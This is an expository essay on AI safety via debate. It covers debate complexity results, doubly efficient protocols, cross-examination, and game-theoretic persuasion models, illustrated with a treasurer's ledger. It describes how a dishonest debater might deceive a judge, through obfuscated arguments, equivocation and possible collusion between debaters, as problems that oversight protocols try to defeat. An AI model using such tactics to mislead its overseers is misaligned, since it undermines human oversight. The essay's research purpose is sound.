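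If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate can settle every problem in **PSPACE**. This is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the question's length, however long the computer takes. Irving and colleagues proved that for every such problem there is a polynomial-time judge for whom perfect play by both debaters produces the right answer.

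The proof is short because it relies mostly on an older theorem. The theorem shows that any PSPACE problem can be written as a game with polynomially many moves and a quick check at the end, in which the first player can force a win exactly when the answer is yes. The debaters play that game, and the one arguing for the correct answer has a winning strategy. Debate of this kind cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, as Barnes and colleagues point out, because a computer can work out who wins by trying every line of play in turn, storing only the current one. Li and colleagues trace the underlying idea to work on alternating Turing machines by Chandra and others in 1981.

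Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2ⁿ. For *n* = 100, a judge counting them directly would have to test more than 10³⁰ numbers. In a debate, Alice states the count for the whole range and the count for its lower half, and the judge subtracts to get her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too. Bob picks the half he says is wrong, Alice splits it the same way, and after 100 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge tests whether that number is prime, which a computer can do in polynomial time. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob cannot win.

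The judge only has to do some subtraction and one test, but the debaters need to know the counts. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

### Halving the ledger

The same search finds the treasurer's bad addition when she lies about a total, writing 68 instead of 63 for the fifth running total. In each round, she states the running total at the midpoint of the disputed stretch, and the opponent says which half contains a mistake.

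| Round | Lines in dispute | Treasurer's midpoint total | Opponent's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | 43 after four lines | Agrees, so the mistake comes later |
| 2 | 5 to 8 | 79 after six lines | Disputes it, so the mistake is in line 5 or 6 |
| 3 | 5 to 6 | 68 after five lines | Disputes it, so the mistake is in line 5 |

Only the step from 43 to 68 is still in dispute. The judge takes out the fifth receipt, which is for 20, adds it to 43, gets 63, and rejects the claim. Narrowing eight lines to one takes three rounds, and narrowing eight million lines to one would take 23.

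The treasurer can't hide the error by lying about a midpoint. In each round, she claims that a stretch of additions leads from one total to another. If that claim is wrong, at least one half of the stretch must be wrong whatever midpoint she states, because two correct halves would make the whole correct. If she had said 48 after four lines instead of 43, the last four additions would have been correct, and the opponent would have directed the judge to the first four.

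But the opponent can lose by answering carelessly. If he accepts 68 in the third round, the only step left to check is the addition from 68 to 79. The sixth receipt is for 11, so the addition is correct, and the judge accepts a false claim.

This way of settling disputes about computations predates its use in AI. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes a weak computer that hands a job to several servers it doesn't trust. If at least one server is honest, the computer gets the right answer in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the job's length. The paper includes a working prototype for Windows programs. An earlier paper, *Probabilistic Debate Systems* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995), shows that if two debaters use the right format, a judge can be nearly certain who won after hearing only a few randomly chosen excerpts.

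### Why some line must fail

The opponent can find a bad line because correct steps from correct inputs cannot produce a wrong answer. Suppose every receipt the treasurer reports is right but her final total is wrong. Some line in her list must then be the first with a wrong total. The receipt on that line and the total before it are both right, so adding them correctly would give the right total. Since the line shows a wrong total, it must fail a local check.

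The argument works for any computation in which each step has exactly one correct result. Let *y* be the correct transcript and *a* the one the debater wrote, and let *t* be the first step where they differ. The entries that step *t* reads, *I*(*t*), all come earlier, so they are the same in both transcripts. Computing step *t* correctly from those entries gives *yₜ*, but the debater wrote a different value, *aₜ*.

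The first wrong line always fails its check, but the lines after it may not. If the opponent names line six of the ledger, he is right that its total is wrong, but it follows correctly from line five, and so the treasurer wins. Lines seven and eight would let him down in the same way. To win, he has to know where the treasurer went wrong, and it isn't enough to know that her answer is false. (If she had made a second bad addition further down, he could name either one. Naming the first wrong line is safe in every case.)

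Irving and colleagues apply the same idea to a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice says that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake. Bob answers that it follows from Theorem 14.2 and Definition 17.6. Alice cannot then dispute Theorem 14.2, because by calling the lemma the first mistake she accepted everything before it. Eventually they reach a single inference, that if the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique, then the free functor is unique. The judge can check this inference without knowing what the terms mean.

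Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about judging a long argument by one step, with good reason. A statement that looks like a simple inference may contain a flaw, and a long debate may be hard to follow even if every step is easy. In theory, a judge who can take in only three statements at a time is still good enough if the statements are not too long, but people may judge worse when they see so little at once.

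The argument also fails if steps involve chance, because then a step has no single correct outcome. A debater simulating the weather could choose the random fluctuations so that each hour is plausible enough to pass a check but the week as a whole is extremely improbable. The 2023 theory has a separate protocol for steps whose outcomes can vary, but the results below assume that they don't.

### Debaters with limited time

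In slides on their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list four problems with the original theory. Human judgement is noisy and expensive, and real debaters do not have unlimited computing power. The fourth is that an honest debater should be able to beat a dishonest one even with less computing power. This requirement makes the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie something one can prove or disprove for a given set of rules.

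A debate is **doubly efficient** if the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. The judge's time must grow at most in proportion to the length of the question and of any queries to a human, and the judge can make only a few such queries. Ideally, the number of human judgements stays the same however long the computation gets. Completeness and soundness must still hold when the dishonest debater has unlimited time.

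Extra time does not help a dishonest treasurer hide one bad addition among the ledger's eight million lines. Wherever she puts it, the opponent would find it by adding up the receipts once and comparing his totals with hers.

Checking a legal contract requires human judgement, unlike adding receipts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent this judgement with a **human-judgement oracle**, a black box that answers questions as a human would. Some steps of the computation are mechanical, while others query the oracle, for example about whether clause 14 contradicts clause 3. The debaters write down what they predict a human would say. If the opponent disputes a prediction, the judge puts the question to a person. In the simplest version, the oracle is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same answer to the same question.

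Debate therefore takes human time only when the judge asks a question. During training, the debaters can make millions of predictions about human opinion, and a person has to check only the disputed one. Irving and colleagues suggest that after training, the system can state its answer without a debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep the debate running without human judges, and trust the first debater's answer unless the second points out a flaw. This later approach is more cautious because the second debater can still catch a mistake in a particular answer.

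Their first theorem, Theorem 5.1, covers the halving search. Suppose a computation takes *T* steps and needs *S* units of memory. Then there is a debate protocol that always reaches the right verdict, in which

- each honest debater takes time O(*T* log *T*), which means at most some fixed multiple of *T* log *T*;
- the judge takes time O(*S* log *T*);
- the number of questions to the oracle is constant.

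The first debater can run the computation once and read the midpoints from the record. The opponent must recompute both halves of the disputed stretch in every round, but the stretch keeps halving, so all the rounds together take at most about 2*T* steps. The extra factor of log *T* comes from keeping track of the current position in memory. The judge reads about log *T* midpoints, each as long as the computation's memory, and then checks one step, which may involve asking a human one question. The protocol as written in the paper mistakenly sends the debate into the half that the opponent has not disputed, but the proof makes the intended rule clear.

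### When a midpoint is too long to read

The midpoint is short when it is a running total. If the club instead kept separate balances for a million members, the midpoint after four million lines would be a list of a million balances, which is too long for the judge to read. The treasurer would have to summarise it, and if her summary were vague, she could cheat by waiting to see which half the opponent attacks and then interpreting the summary so that this half is correct.

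Barnes and colleagues met the same difficulty in their physics debates. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, "its displacement" increases and so the water spills over. If "its" refers to only the ice, the displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill over. If "its" refers to the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater switched between the two meanings depending on which part of the argument was under attack.

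Their remedy was **cross-examination**, in which a debater can question copies of the other debater that can't see each other's answers. The opponent asks a copy of the treasurer, made before the argument started, what member 512's balance was after line four million. The copy doesn't know which half the opponent plans to attack, so it can't tailor its answer. If copies give different answers, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. If they all agree, the treasurer has in effect committed herself to a whole list of balances, which the opponent can search for a mistake.

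In one example debate, the dishonest debater says that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The debate narrows to the claim that there are two primes between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, the claim is true, but adding those two primes to the primes up to 5 counts 5 twice. If "between" excludes 5, the claim is false, because 7 is the only prime in that range. A copy of the dishonest debater, questioned before the honest debater has chosen a line of attack, says that "between" excludes 5, so the honest debater attacks the count of two.

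Asking a copy is easy with a language model, because one can rerun the model with the later messages removed. Nobody can copy a person, so Barnes and colleagues used substitutes. Under one set of rules, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can take the debate back to the point the question was about. The other debater then confirms the answer, and they replay the debate from there.

If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to **NEXP**, the class of problems in which a yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. Such a proof can be far too long for anyone to write down, but copies of a debater can answer questions about any line of it.

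### Writing everything down

Cross-examination also makes the halving search unnecessary. Theorem 5.3 of Brown-Cohen and colleagues covers their simplest protocol, in which the first debater writes the entire transcript and the opponent names one step for the judge to check, along with the earlier entries it depends on. If the claim is false, the opponent can run the computation and name the first line that differs from its own.

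The honest debaters still take time O(*T* log *T*) and the number of questions to the oracle is still constant, but the judge's time falls to O(*l* log *T*), where *l* is the length of a question to the oracle. The judge's time no longer depends on how much memory the computation uses. Even if the club had a million members, the judge would read only the one or two balances that the disputed receipt affects.

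Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a debate with cross-examination as one in which the debaters and the judge may question separate copies of the debaters, and the judge may read selected parts of the transcript. The protocol for Theorem 5.3 needs only the selective reading. Once a treasurer has written down every balance, she cannot change one in response to an attack, so questioning a copy of her would not help. Copies are more useful when the transcript is too long to write out.

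Even with a full transcript, the judge has to read the number of the disputed line, and longer transcripts need longer line numbers. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count every bit the judge reads. They consider a circuit, a computation built from simple logical operations called gates, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one he says is wrong. If there are *s* gates, the judge reads log₂ *s* bits to identify the gate, one bit for its value and two for its inputs. For a circuit with about a million gates, the total is 23 bits.

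The debaters can also find the disputed place by tracing the circuit back from its output towards its inputs. Suppose Alice says that the output is 0 and the last gate is an AND gate, which gives 0 if either of its inputs is 0. She has to point to an input that is 0. If that input comes from an OR gate, which gives 1 if either input is 1, Bob has to point to an input that is 1, and so on until they reach a bit of the question, which the judge can look up. The judge reads one bit per level of the circuit, plus one more. For a circuit with *n*² gates in *n* levels, that is *n* + 1 bits, compared with 2 log₂ *n* + 3 if Alice writes everything down.

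If the right answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, the judge in any protocol must read at least log₂ *n* bits. This is because a judge who reads *l* bits, choosing each based on the ones before, can consult at most 2*ˡ* different places across all possible debates, and those places must include every bit of the question. The paper also proves that a logarithmic number of bits is enough for any problem that debate with a polynomial-time judge can settle. To achieve this, Alice also writes out the judge's own reasoning, and Bob can point to a mistake in it. These debaters again have unlimited computing power, so the result doesn't show how hard they have to work.

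### Proposing a solution

So far, everyone has known in advance which computation to run. But often someone wants the AI system to come up with a plan and then show that it will work. Theorem 7.1 covers this case. The first debater proposes a solution, called a **witness**, and then writes out the transcript of a computation that checks it. The rest of the debate goes as before.

Suppose the treasurer claims that some of the eight receipts add up to exactly 50. Her witness is a list of four receipts, for 7, 15, 20 and 8, and her transcript is the running totals 7, 22, 42 and 50. The opponent only has to check her additions, not search for a combination himself. If she had claimed that some of the receipts add up to 95, she would have had to write a false line somewhere, whichever receipts she listed. All eight add up to 96 and the smallest is for 7, so leaving out any receipt gives at most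 89.

Theorem 7.1 has the same resource bounds as Theorem 5.3. Its statement gives the debaters' time as O(*T*), but its proof reuses the earlier protocol, which takes O(*T* log *T*). These bounds don't include the time needed to find the witness. With a million receipts, finding a combination that adds up to a given amount could take impossibly long, and a treasurer who can't find one will lose the debate even if one exists. The theorem's guarantee that a true claim wins applies only if the honest debater already has a witness to show.

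| Protocol | What the first debater provides | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Statements in turn | No limit | Polynomial | No separate limit |
| Theorem 5.1 | About log *T* midpoints | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*S* log *T*) | Constant |
| Theorem 5.3 | The full transcript | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*l* log *T*) | Constant |
| Theorem 7.1 | A solution and the full transcript of checking it | O(*T* log *T*), once it has the solution | O(*l* log *T*) | Constant |

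### What a patient reader could have checked

The 2023 theorems apply to problems that people could settle without a debate, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the debaters can write out their reasoning, and that humans who read all of it carefully could judge whether it was right. The debate saves a team of lawyers from checking every line of the contract, but it doesn't help if the contract's merits would still be unclear to them after they had read it all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and they concede that this may overestimate what AI systems can do.

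The 2018 theorem also covers arguments too long for anyone to read or write out, such as a list of the 10³⁰ primality tests behind a count of the primes below 2¹⁰⁰. A debate of 100 rounds can settle the count because the debaters mention only the parts in dispute. But in every round Bob has to know which half of the range Alice has miscounted, which takes something close to unlimited computing power. Barnes and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume he has this much. If both debaters have limited power, a dishonest one may produce an argument so long or confusing that the honest one cannot find the flaw. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only computations that the honest debater has enough computing power to run from beginning to end. Some powerful AI systems may reach their conclusions in polynomial time without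 a transcript short enough for a human to verify, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can handle such cases.

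## What does an informed opponent add when the disputed matter is a fact?

A listener who can check only one fact makes no errors if an opponent tells him which one to check, provided the opponent knows every fact and wants him to answer no.

1. The speaker states a value for every fact. If the stated values would not justify a yes even if they were true, the listener says no.
2. The opponent names one fact.
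3. The listener checks that fact. He says yes if its true value matches the one the speaker stated, and no if it doesn't.

If the true values justify a yes, the speaker states them, and the check finds a match whichever fact the opponent names. If they don't, any list that would justify a yes misstates at least one fact. The opponent names a misstated fact, and the listener says no. This argument works for any number of facts and however common liars are. In the terms of debate theory, *c* = 1 and *s* = 0. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) mentions a version with five facts.

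With only the speaker to help, the lowest possible error rate was 1/4 for the employer with two referees. For the court with two witnesses, it was 1/6 or 1/3, depending on what the lawyer had to show. With an informed opponent, all three rates fall to zero.

### The line of the proof that fails

Under the L-principle, the employer's errors for three types of worker sum to at least one because he must treat all workers who send the same message alike. In the proof, he calls the first referee and hires on a good report with probability *a*₁, whichever worker is speaking.

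An opponent makes which referee the employer calls depend on the worker's true record. If a worker who did well in both jobs says so, the opponent may name either referee, and both give good reports. If a worker who did well only in the first job claims to have done well in both, the opponent names the second referee. The employer now calls the first referee about her with probability zero instead of *a*₁, so the second line of the proof, that the employer's error for her is at least *a*₀ + *a*₁, no longer follows. The third line fails in the same way for the worker who did well only in the second job. With the opponent, the three errors sum to zero.

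The employer still makes just one phone call, and he doesn't have to believe anything the opponent says, because the opponent only supplies a name. With a ledger of eight million receipts, the opponent supplies a line number, which takes 23 bits to write down. If the treasurer has misreported one receipt, checking one at random has a one in eight million chance of finding it, while an opponent who has read the receipts finds it every time. This advantage over random checking grows with the number of facts.

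### Why the whole claim has to come first

Suppose that both witnesses said the getaway car was red, and the lawyer wants the court to believe they disagreed. If she only has to claim that the colours differ, the opponent has no specific claim to challenge. He can send the court to either witness, who will say red, but the lawyer can then say the other one said blue. The court has used its only check and still doesn't know whether the colours differ.

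The opponent also adds nothing if he and the lawyer have to submit their statements at the same time. The lawyer misreports one of the two witnesses, chosen at random. The opponent knows what both witnesses said, but he hasn't heard how the lawyer quotes them, so he has to guess which one is misreported. He guesses right half the time, so the court does only as well as it did by tossing its own coin.

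Sometimes the claim is obvious without being stated. If the employer hires only workers who did well in both jobs, only one record would get a worker hired, so the opponent could name a referee before the worker speaks.

### A weak opponent or a bad check

As long as the check works, an incompetent or malicious opponent cannot harm a speaker whose claim is true, because every fact he might name will match. The listener relies on the opponent only to stop false claims. Suppose the opponent has seen only four of the club's eight receipts and the treasurer knows which four. She will misreport one of the others, and he will have to guess among them, so he will find the lie one time in four. If she bribes him, he will name a receipt that she reported truthfully, and the lie will never be caught. The listener would then do better to draw a receipt at random, which would catch her one time in eight.

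The check has to work on every fact the opponent might name, not just on average. Suppose the treasurer truthfully claims that the club spent at least 90, but the receipt for 8 has faded and looks like one for 3. A listener who draws a receipt at random will pick that one one time in eight and wrongly reject the claim, while a hostile opponent will pick it every time. A lying treasurer will put her lie wherever the check is least likely to reveal it. Adding an opponent therefore removes the errors that come from checking the wrong fact, but makes the errors of the check itself more frequent.

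### Believing a claim until someone refutes it

In many disputes, the decision maker can't look anything up and depends on the evidence the speakers bring. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, ask when the decision maker can still reach the whole truth while knowing very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. They find that the speakers need to be able to prove surprisingly little if the decision maker knows that their interests conflict, because at least one speaker will want to correct any wrong conclusion the decision maker is about to draw.

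Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, gives an example with two lawyers who both know how much damage a plaintiff suffered. The plaintiff's lawyer wants the court to award a large sum, and the defendant's lawyer wants a small one. Only the defendant's lawyer has evidence, and it is very weak. It lets her disprove one incorrect amount of her choice. The plaintiff's lawyer names a figure first, then the defendant's lawyer presents her evidence and names her own figure. The court believes the plaintiff's lawyer unless the defendant's lawyer disproves the plaintiff's figure, in which case it believes the defendant's lawyer.

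Suppose the true damage is 70,000. If the plaintiff's lawyer claims any other amount, such as 90,000 or 50,000, the defendant's lawyer proves her wrong and says that the damage was zero, and the court awards nothing. She can safely claim only 70,000, because no evidence against it exists, so she tells the truth. The evidence against a false claim could not by itself have shown the court the true amount, because proof that the damage was not 90,000 leaves every other amount possible.

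Lipman notes that this doesn't work if the lawyers speak simultaneously. The defendant's lawyer would have to choose which exaggeration to disprove before hearing it, like the opponent who had to guess which witness the lawyer would misquote. It also doesn't work with only one speaker. Mathis (2008) points out in *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion* that Lipman and Seppi's result relies on competition between speakers with conflicting preferences.

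Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012), in *Implementation with partial provability*, say that a piece of evidence refutes a state of the world if the person presenting it could not have had it in that state. Whatever the true amount is, the court's rule requires the defendant's lawyer to have evidence that refutes each false amount the plaintiff's lawyer would rather have the court believe. She doesn't need evidence that establishes the true amount. Facts that a listener can check always meet this requirement, because a false list of facts must differ from the true list somewhere, and the true value there refutes the false list.

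The evidence that the parties hold may not be enough to refute a false claim. Ben-Porath and Lipman repeat an example from Lipman and Seppi, in which someone who can play the piano proves it by playing. Someone who can't play has no way to prove that, because a pianist could make the same random noises. An opponent therefore couldn't refute a false claim to be able to play, and the listener would have to ask the speaker to play.

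Lipman and Seppi assume that all speakers can prove the same things and that their interests conflict. Ben-Porath and Lipman need neither assumption, because they let the designer of the rules move money between the participants. Roughly, their condition is that if two states call for different decisions, at least one participant can prove something in one state that they can't prove in the other. The designer can then construct a game in which every equilibrium leads to the right decision, whatever the participants want. Two participants are enough if the payments can be large, and three are enough if the payments must be tiny. Nobody pays anything in equilibrium, and the results hold even if participants can forge evidence, as long as forgery costs them something. *Direct implementation with evidence* (Banerjee, Chen and Sun, 2024) shows that the same condition is enough for a game in which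 the participants simply report the state. An opponent who shares the speaker's interests is therefore less of a problem for someone who can impose fines than for a listener who can only say yes or no.

### Five reports and two arguments

A listener can still make errors when two informed parties have conflicting interests and reliable evidence, if the rules restrict what the parties may say. *Debates and Decisions* shows this with a model that has five facts. In one version, an expert has written five reports, one for each weekday, saying which of two television channels was better that day. Anna argues for channel A and Ben for channel B, and both have read all the reports. The listener has read none of them and wants to pick the channel that was better on more days.

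The listener has time for only two reports. The debaters can only cite reports that favour their own channel. They can't lie, make claims about reports they don't show, or concede a day. There are 32 possible combinations of reports, and Glazer and Rubinstein count how many lead to the wrong channel under the best possible rule.

If only Anna speaks and cites two reports, the minimum number of errors is four, as in the identical problem with five people's opinions. If Anna and Ben each cite one report simultaneously, the minimum rises to five. One of the best rules for this case arranges the days in a circle, so that Friday is next to Monday, and has Anna win unless Ben cites a day next to hers. Suppose channel A was better only on Monday and Tuesday. Ben can beat Monday by citing Friday, and Tuesday by citing Wednesday, so each debater tries to outguess the other, and Anna wins half the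 time although she should always lose. Ten of the 32 combinations lead to this kind of guessing, so the rule makes five errors on average.

If Anna goes first and Ben replies, the minimum is three. A rule that achieves it lists the replies with which Ben can win.

| Anna cites | Ben wins if he can cite | Anna can win this way if channel A was better on |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday | Monday and Tuesday |
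| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday | Tuesday, Wednesday and Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday | Wednesday and Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday | Tuesday, Thursday and Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday | Monday, Thursday and Friday |

Anna wins wrongly if channel A was better only on Monday and Tuesday, or only on Wednesday and Thursday. She loses wrongly if it was better only on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. The rule picks the right channel in the other 29 combinations.

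To see why no rule for this kind of debate can do better, note that Anna has five possible opening moves, and each of them wins if a particular set of days favours her, namely the day she cites and all the days with which Ben could answer it. There are ten ways for exactly three days to favour her. A set of three days covers one of these ways, and a set of two days covers three of them but also lets her win wrongly when only those two days favour her. With no sets of two, her five moves cover at most five of the ten, which leaves five errors. One set of two covers three and the other four moves cover at most four more, which leaves three uncovered and one wrong win. Two sets of two and three sets of three cover at most nine, so at least one is uncovered and two wins are wrong, which makes three errors. With three or more sets of two, there are at least three wrong wins. (A set of one day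 would cause five errors by itself.)

Under the rule in the table, a debater cannot answer Monday's report by citing Wednesday's, or Wednesday's by citing Monday's, although the two reports carry equal weight. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every best rule for this debate has some such pair. The strength of a reply depends on what it replies to, because the listener also learns from what the debater didn't say. If Ben doesn't answer Monday's report with Tuesday's, the listener infers that Tuesday's report favours Anna.

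Glazer and Rubinstein put a similar case to 58 students at Tel Aviv University. The opponent has cited Tuesday's report, and the student can answer with either Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69 per cent thought Wednesday's was the better answer. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that people take a reply citing Thursday's report as an admission that Wednesday's supports the opponent. The answers fit this explanation, but the students weren't debating for stakes, and nobody measured whether interpreting replies this way helped a listener decide.

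The errors come from the limit on what Anna can say. She could have a majority of exactly three days in ten ways, but she has only five ways to open. If she may instead list three days, and Ben wins only by showing that one of them favoured channel B, the listener never errs, although he now sees just one report. Glazer and Rubinstein describe another debate without errors, in which Anna may either cite a day in her favour or concede a day to Ben. If she cites a day, Ben must answer with one of the next two days in the circle. If she concedes a day, he must answer with the day before it or one of the two days after it. This gives her ten opening moves, each of which amounts to claiming a different set of three days. If she has a majority, at least one of these moves leaves Ben without an answer. If she doesn't, he can always answer.

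### One pixel and six pixels

Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures, where every pixel is a fact that both debaters can see and the judge can't. In one game, two people argue whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. They can say anything and draw rectangles to show which part of the picture they mean, but a debater can reveal only one pixel.

Suppose an image shows a cat. Alice says so, and adds that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob has said that the image shows a dog, so he can't agree, and says that the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be visible at the top or bottom of a thin rectangle around that point. Bob has to invent another explanation, and eventually they disagree about the colour of one pixel. Alice reveals that pixel and wins. If a debater could refute a claim by revealing her pixel but doesn't, the judge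 can treat this as conceding the claim.

A single green pixel can contradict what Bob has said, even though it can't show that a picture contains a cat. In the procedure without errors, a speaker would state the colour of every pixel. Bob never does, but each answer commits him to more of them, and Alice needs only one that is wrong. Irving and colleagues report that the honest player tended to win in informal games, and that they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar a fair chance. These games are weak evidence about AI systems, which might be much better than people at quickly inventing a detailed false picture.

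Irving and colleagues' machine experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained a classifier, a program that assigns labels, to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels, and made it the judge. The judge named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time when given six random pixels, and 88.9 per cent of the time when two debaters took turns choosing the six. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent. The debaters chose each pixel by searching ahead through possible moves, as a chess program does, and were not trained to play.

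The honest debater did better when the liar had to commit to a digit in advance. Without that commitment, the liar wins if the judge prefers any digit other than the correct one, so he only needs to choose pixels that make a 7 look doubtful. Once he has said that the 7 is a 1, he must find pixels that fit a 1 better than a 7.

Even so, the judge got about one image in nine wrong with six pixels. Naming a digit specifies much less than listing all 784 pixel values, because people write a 7 in many ways and the liar doesn't have to say which pixels should be dark. The classifier had also learned from random pixels, so it didn't account for who had chosen the six it saw or what they had left out.

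### Feature debates

The judge in Kovařík and Carey's feature debates has the same weakness. The world consists of features, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. Two debaters each give an answer and then take turns revealing features. The judge starts with a probability for every possible world, updates these probabilities on the revealed values, and favours the debater whose answer is closer to the resulting estimate. Both debaters know all the features and the judge can verify one of them, so neither debater can gain by misstating a feature. They can mislead the judge only by choosing which features to reveal.

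If the debate lasts long enough to reveal every feature that affects the answer, the true answer wins. Shorter debates can fail, and Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that are especially difficult.

**Unfair questions** need much more evidence for one answer than for the other. Suppose the question is whether ten features all equal 1. Each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and all ten are in fact 1. The honest debater can reveal only five of them, while the opponent uses his turns on irrelevant features. The judge then puts the chance that all ten are 1 at 1 in 32 and favours the opponent, who answered no.

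Other debates are **unstable**, because the next feature could always overturn the result. If the question is whether an odd number of the ten features are 1, a judge who has seen nine of them still considers both answers equally likely.

The last kind involves **distracting evidence**, which seems to favour the wrong answer and takes a long time to explain away, so a debater with a bad case can use it to stall. For example, an employer might learn that a worker was absent for three months, and run out of time before hearing that she was in hospital and that her manager had approved the leave.

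The procedure with a complete claim handles the question about the ten features. The debater who says yes claims that all ten are 1, and the opponent must name one that is 0 but can't, so the claim stands after a single check. The procedure also handles the question about the odd number, because the debater who says odd must list ten values, and if the true number is even, at least one listed value is false. The judge in a feature debate has the same two informed debaters and can see many more features, but he gets these questions wrong because he never makes anyone commit to values for the features that remain hidden.

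### Fixing the rule in advance

In all of these procedures, the results depend on who chooses the rule and when. Lipman describes a model from Fishman and Hagerty in which a seller can show a buyer just one attribute of a product. Each attribute is either high or low, and the buyer pays the number of high attributes he expects the product to have. In one equilibrium, the seller shows a high attribute picked at random, so the buyer learns only that there is at least one. In another, she shows the first high attribute on the list, so a buyer who sees the third attribute knows that the first two are low. With three attributes, each equally likely to be high or low, the buyer's average squared error is 3/7 in the random equilibrium and 5/16 in the ordered one. Nothing in the game ensures that the players reach the better equilibrium.

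An opponent doesn't remove this problem if the listener is free to decide as he likes. The rule with three errors is an equilibrium of the television debate even when the listener has made no promise. But Glazer and Rubinstein describe another equilibrium that they consider particularly natural. Anna cites the earliest day that favours her, Ben cites the first later day that favours him, and the listener assumes that any day a debater skipped favours the other side. This equilibrium produces seven errors.

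The procedure without errors has bad equilibria too. Suppose the court has made no promise and believes that the lawyer's quotations and the opponent's choice of witness are uninformative. Given one testimony alone, the colours still probably differ, so the court releases every suspect. The lawyer and the opponent then have no reason to choose their words carefully, which makes the court's belief correct. The court errs one time in three, but would never err if it had promised to follow the procedure.

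In AI debate, the developer makes this promise by writing the rule into the training reward. The debater who wins under the rule gets the higher score, so the judge is no longer a player. The two debaters then play a zero-sum game, and all equilibria of such a game give the same result. To see why, suppose that a claim succeeded with probability 0.9 in one equilibrium and 0.4 in another. In the second equilibrium, the debater defending the claim could switch to her strategy from the first. Her opponent's reply in the first equilibrium was already the best possible, so no reply can push her chances below 0.9. She would gain by switching, so the second set of strategies was not an equilibrium.

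The debaters therefore need only play well. They don't need to agree on how to read each other's silences, as the players in the seller's game or the uncommitted court would. But the shared result can still be wrong if the rule is bad. Even under the best rule for citing one report each in turn, Anna loses in every equilibrium when channel A was better on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. The argument also assumes that the debaters care only about winning. If both also want something else, such as a third party's approval, they may gain by cooperating, and the game is no longer zero-sum. A human judge who departs from the announced rule also changes the game, because training will teach the debaters to win under the rule the judge actually applies.

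Even when the speaker has committed to the stated values, the listener must still read them and decide whether they would justify a yes before asking the opponent to name a false one. The employer can do this easily because there are only two jobs to consider, but a listener who receives a list of eight million receipts cannot add them up. If the treasurer reports every receipt correctly but misstates the total, the opponent has no false fact to name, because the only mistake is in the addition.

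## How does checking a computed step differ from checking a fact?

When the mistake is in the addition, the opponent has no false receipt to name, but he can name a false line if the treasurer has written out her running totals. If these lines could serve as the facts in Glazer and Rubinstein's model, the model's results would apply to debate without further work. Neither of the two obvious ways to treat the lines as facts quite works.

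### Running totals as facts

A problem in Glazer and Rubinstein's model consists of a list of facts, a set of acceptable types and a probability for every type. In the ledger, the facts are the eight true running totals, and a type is acceptable if its last total is at least 100. The listener may check one fact, so he checks the last total, finds 96 and says no. He never makes a mistake, and he doesn't need to hear from the treasurer. The L-principle sets no limit here because it applies only when two unacceptable types each differ from the same acceptable type in a different fact. In the ledger, only a change in the last total can make an acceptable type unacceptable.

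The listener does this well only because the model limits the number of checks and ignores the work each one takes. He can check the fifth receipt by taking it out of the box, but the eighth total isn't in the box, so he has to add up all eight receipts to find it. With eight million lines, a single check could require him to do the whole computation, which a debate is supposed to spare him.

The probabilities are also a problem. In the debate model, everyone can consult the receipts, which determine the totals, but the judge hasn't added them up. Glazer and Rubinstein's listener draws every conclusion that follows from what he knows, so once he has the receipts, he is certain that the total is 96. Their model can describe a listener who hasn't seen the receipts, but not one in the judge's position.

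### Results of checks as facts

Alternatively, the facts could be the results of the eight local checks, each a pass or a fail. A check then takes one addition, as it should. The judge wants to accept a transcript that ends at 100 or more only if all eight lines pass, much as the employer wanted to hire only workers with two good references.

But the worker's record existed before she applied for the job, whereas the treasurer decides which lines pass or fail as she writes them. If the receipts come to 96, she can't reach 100 with all eight lines passing, but she can choose which lines fail, from just one to all eight. Even if the judge knows how often treasurers make false claims, there is no fixed chance that line five will fail. Suppose that half of all bad additions so far have been in line eight, and the judge announces a plan to always check that line. Treasurers will put their bad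 additions in other lines, whereas an employer who always calls the second referee doesn't change how anyone performed in the second job.

Glazer and Rubinstein's linear programme weights each type by its frequency. Here the frequencies depend on the rule the programme is supposed to find, so nobody can supply them beforehand.

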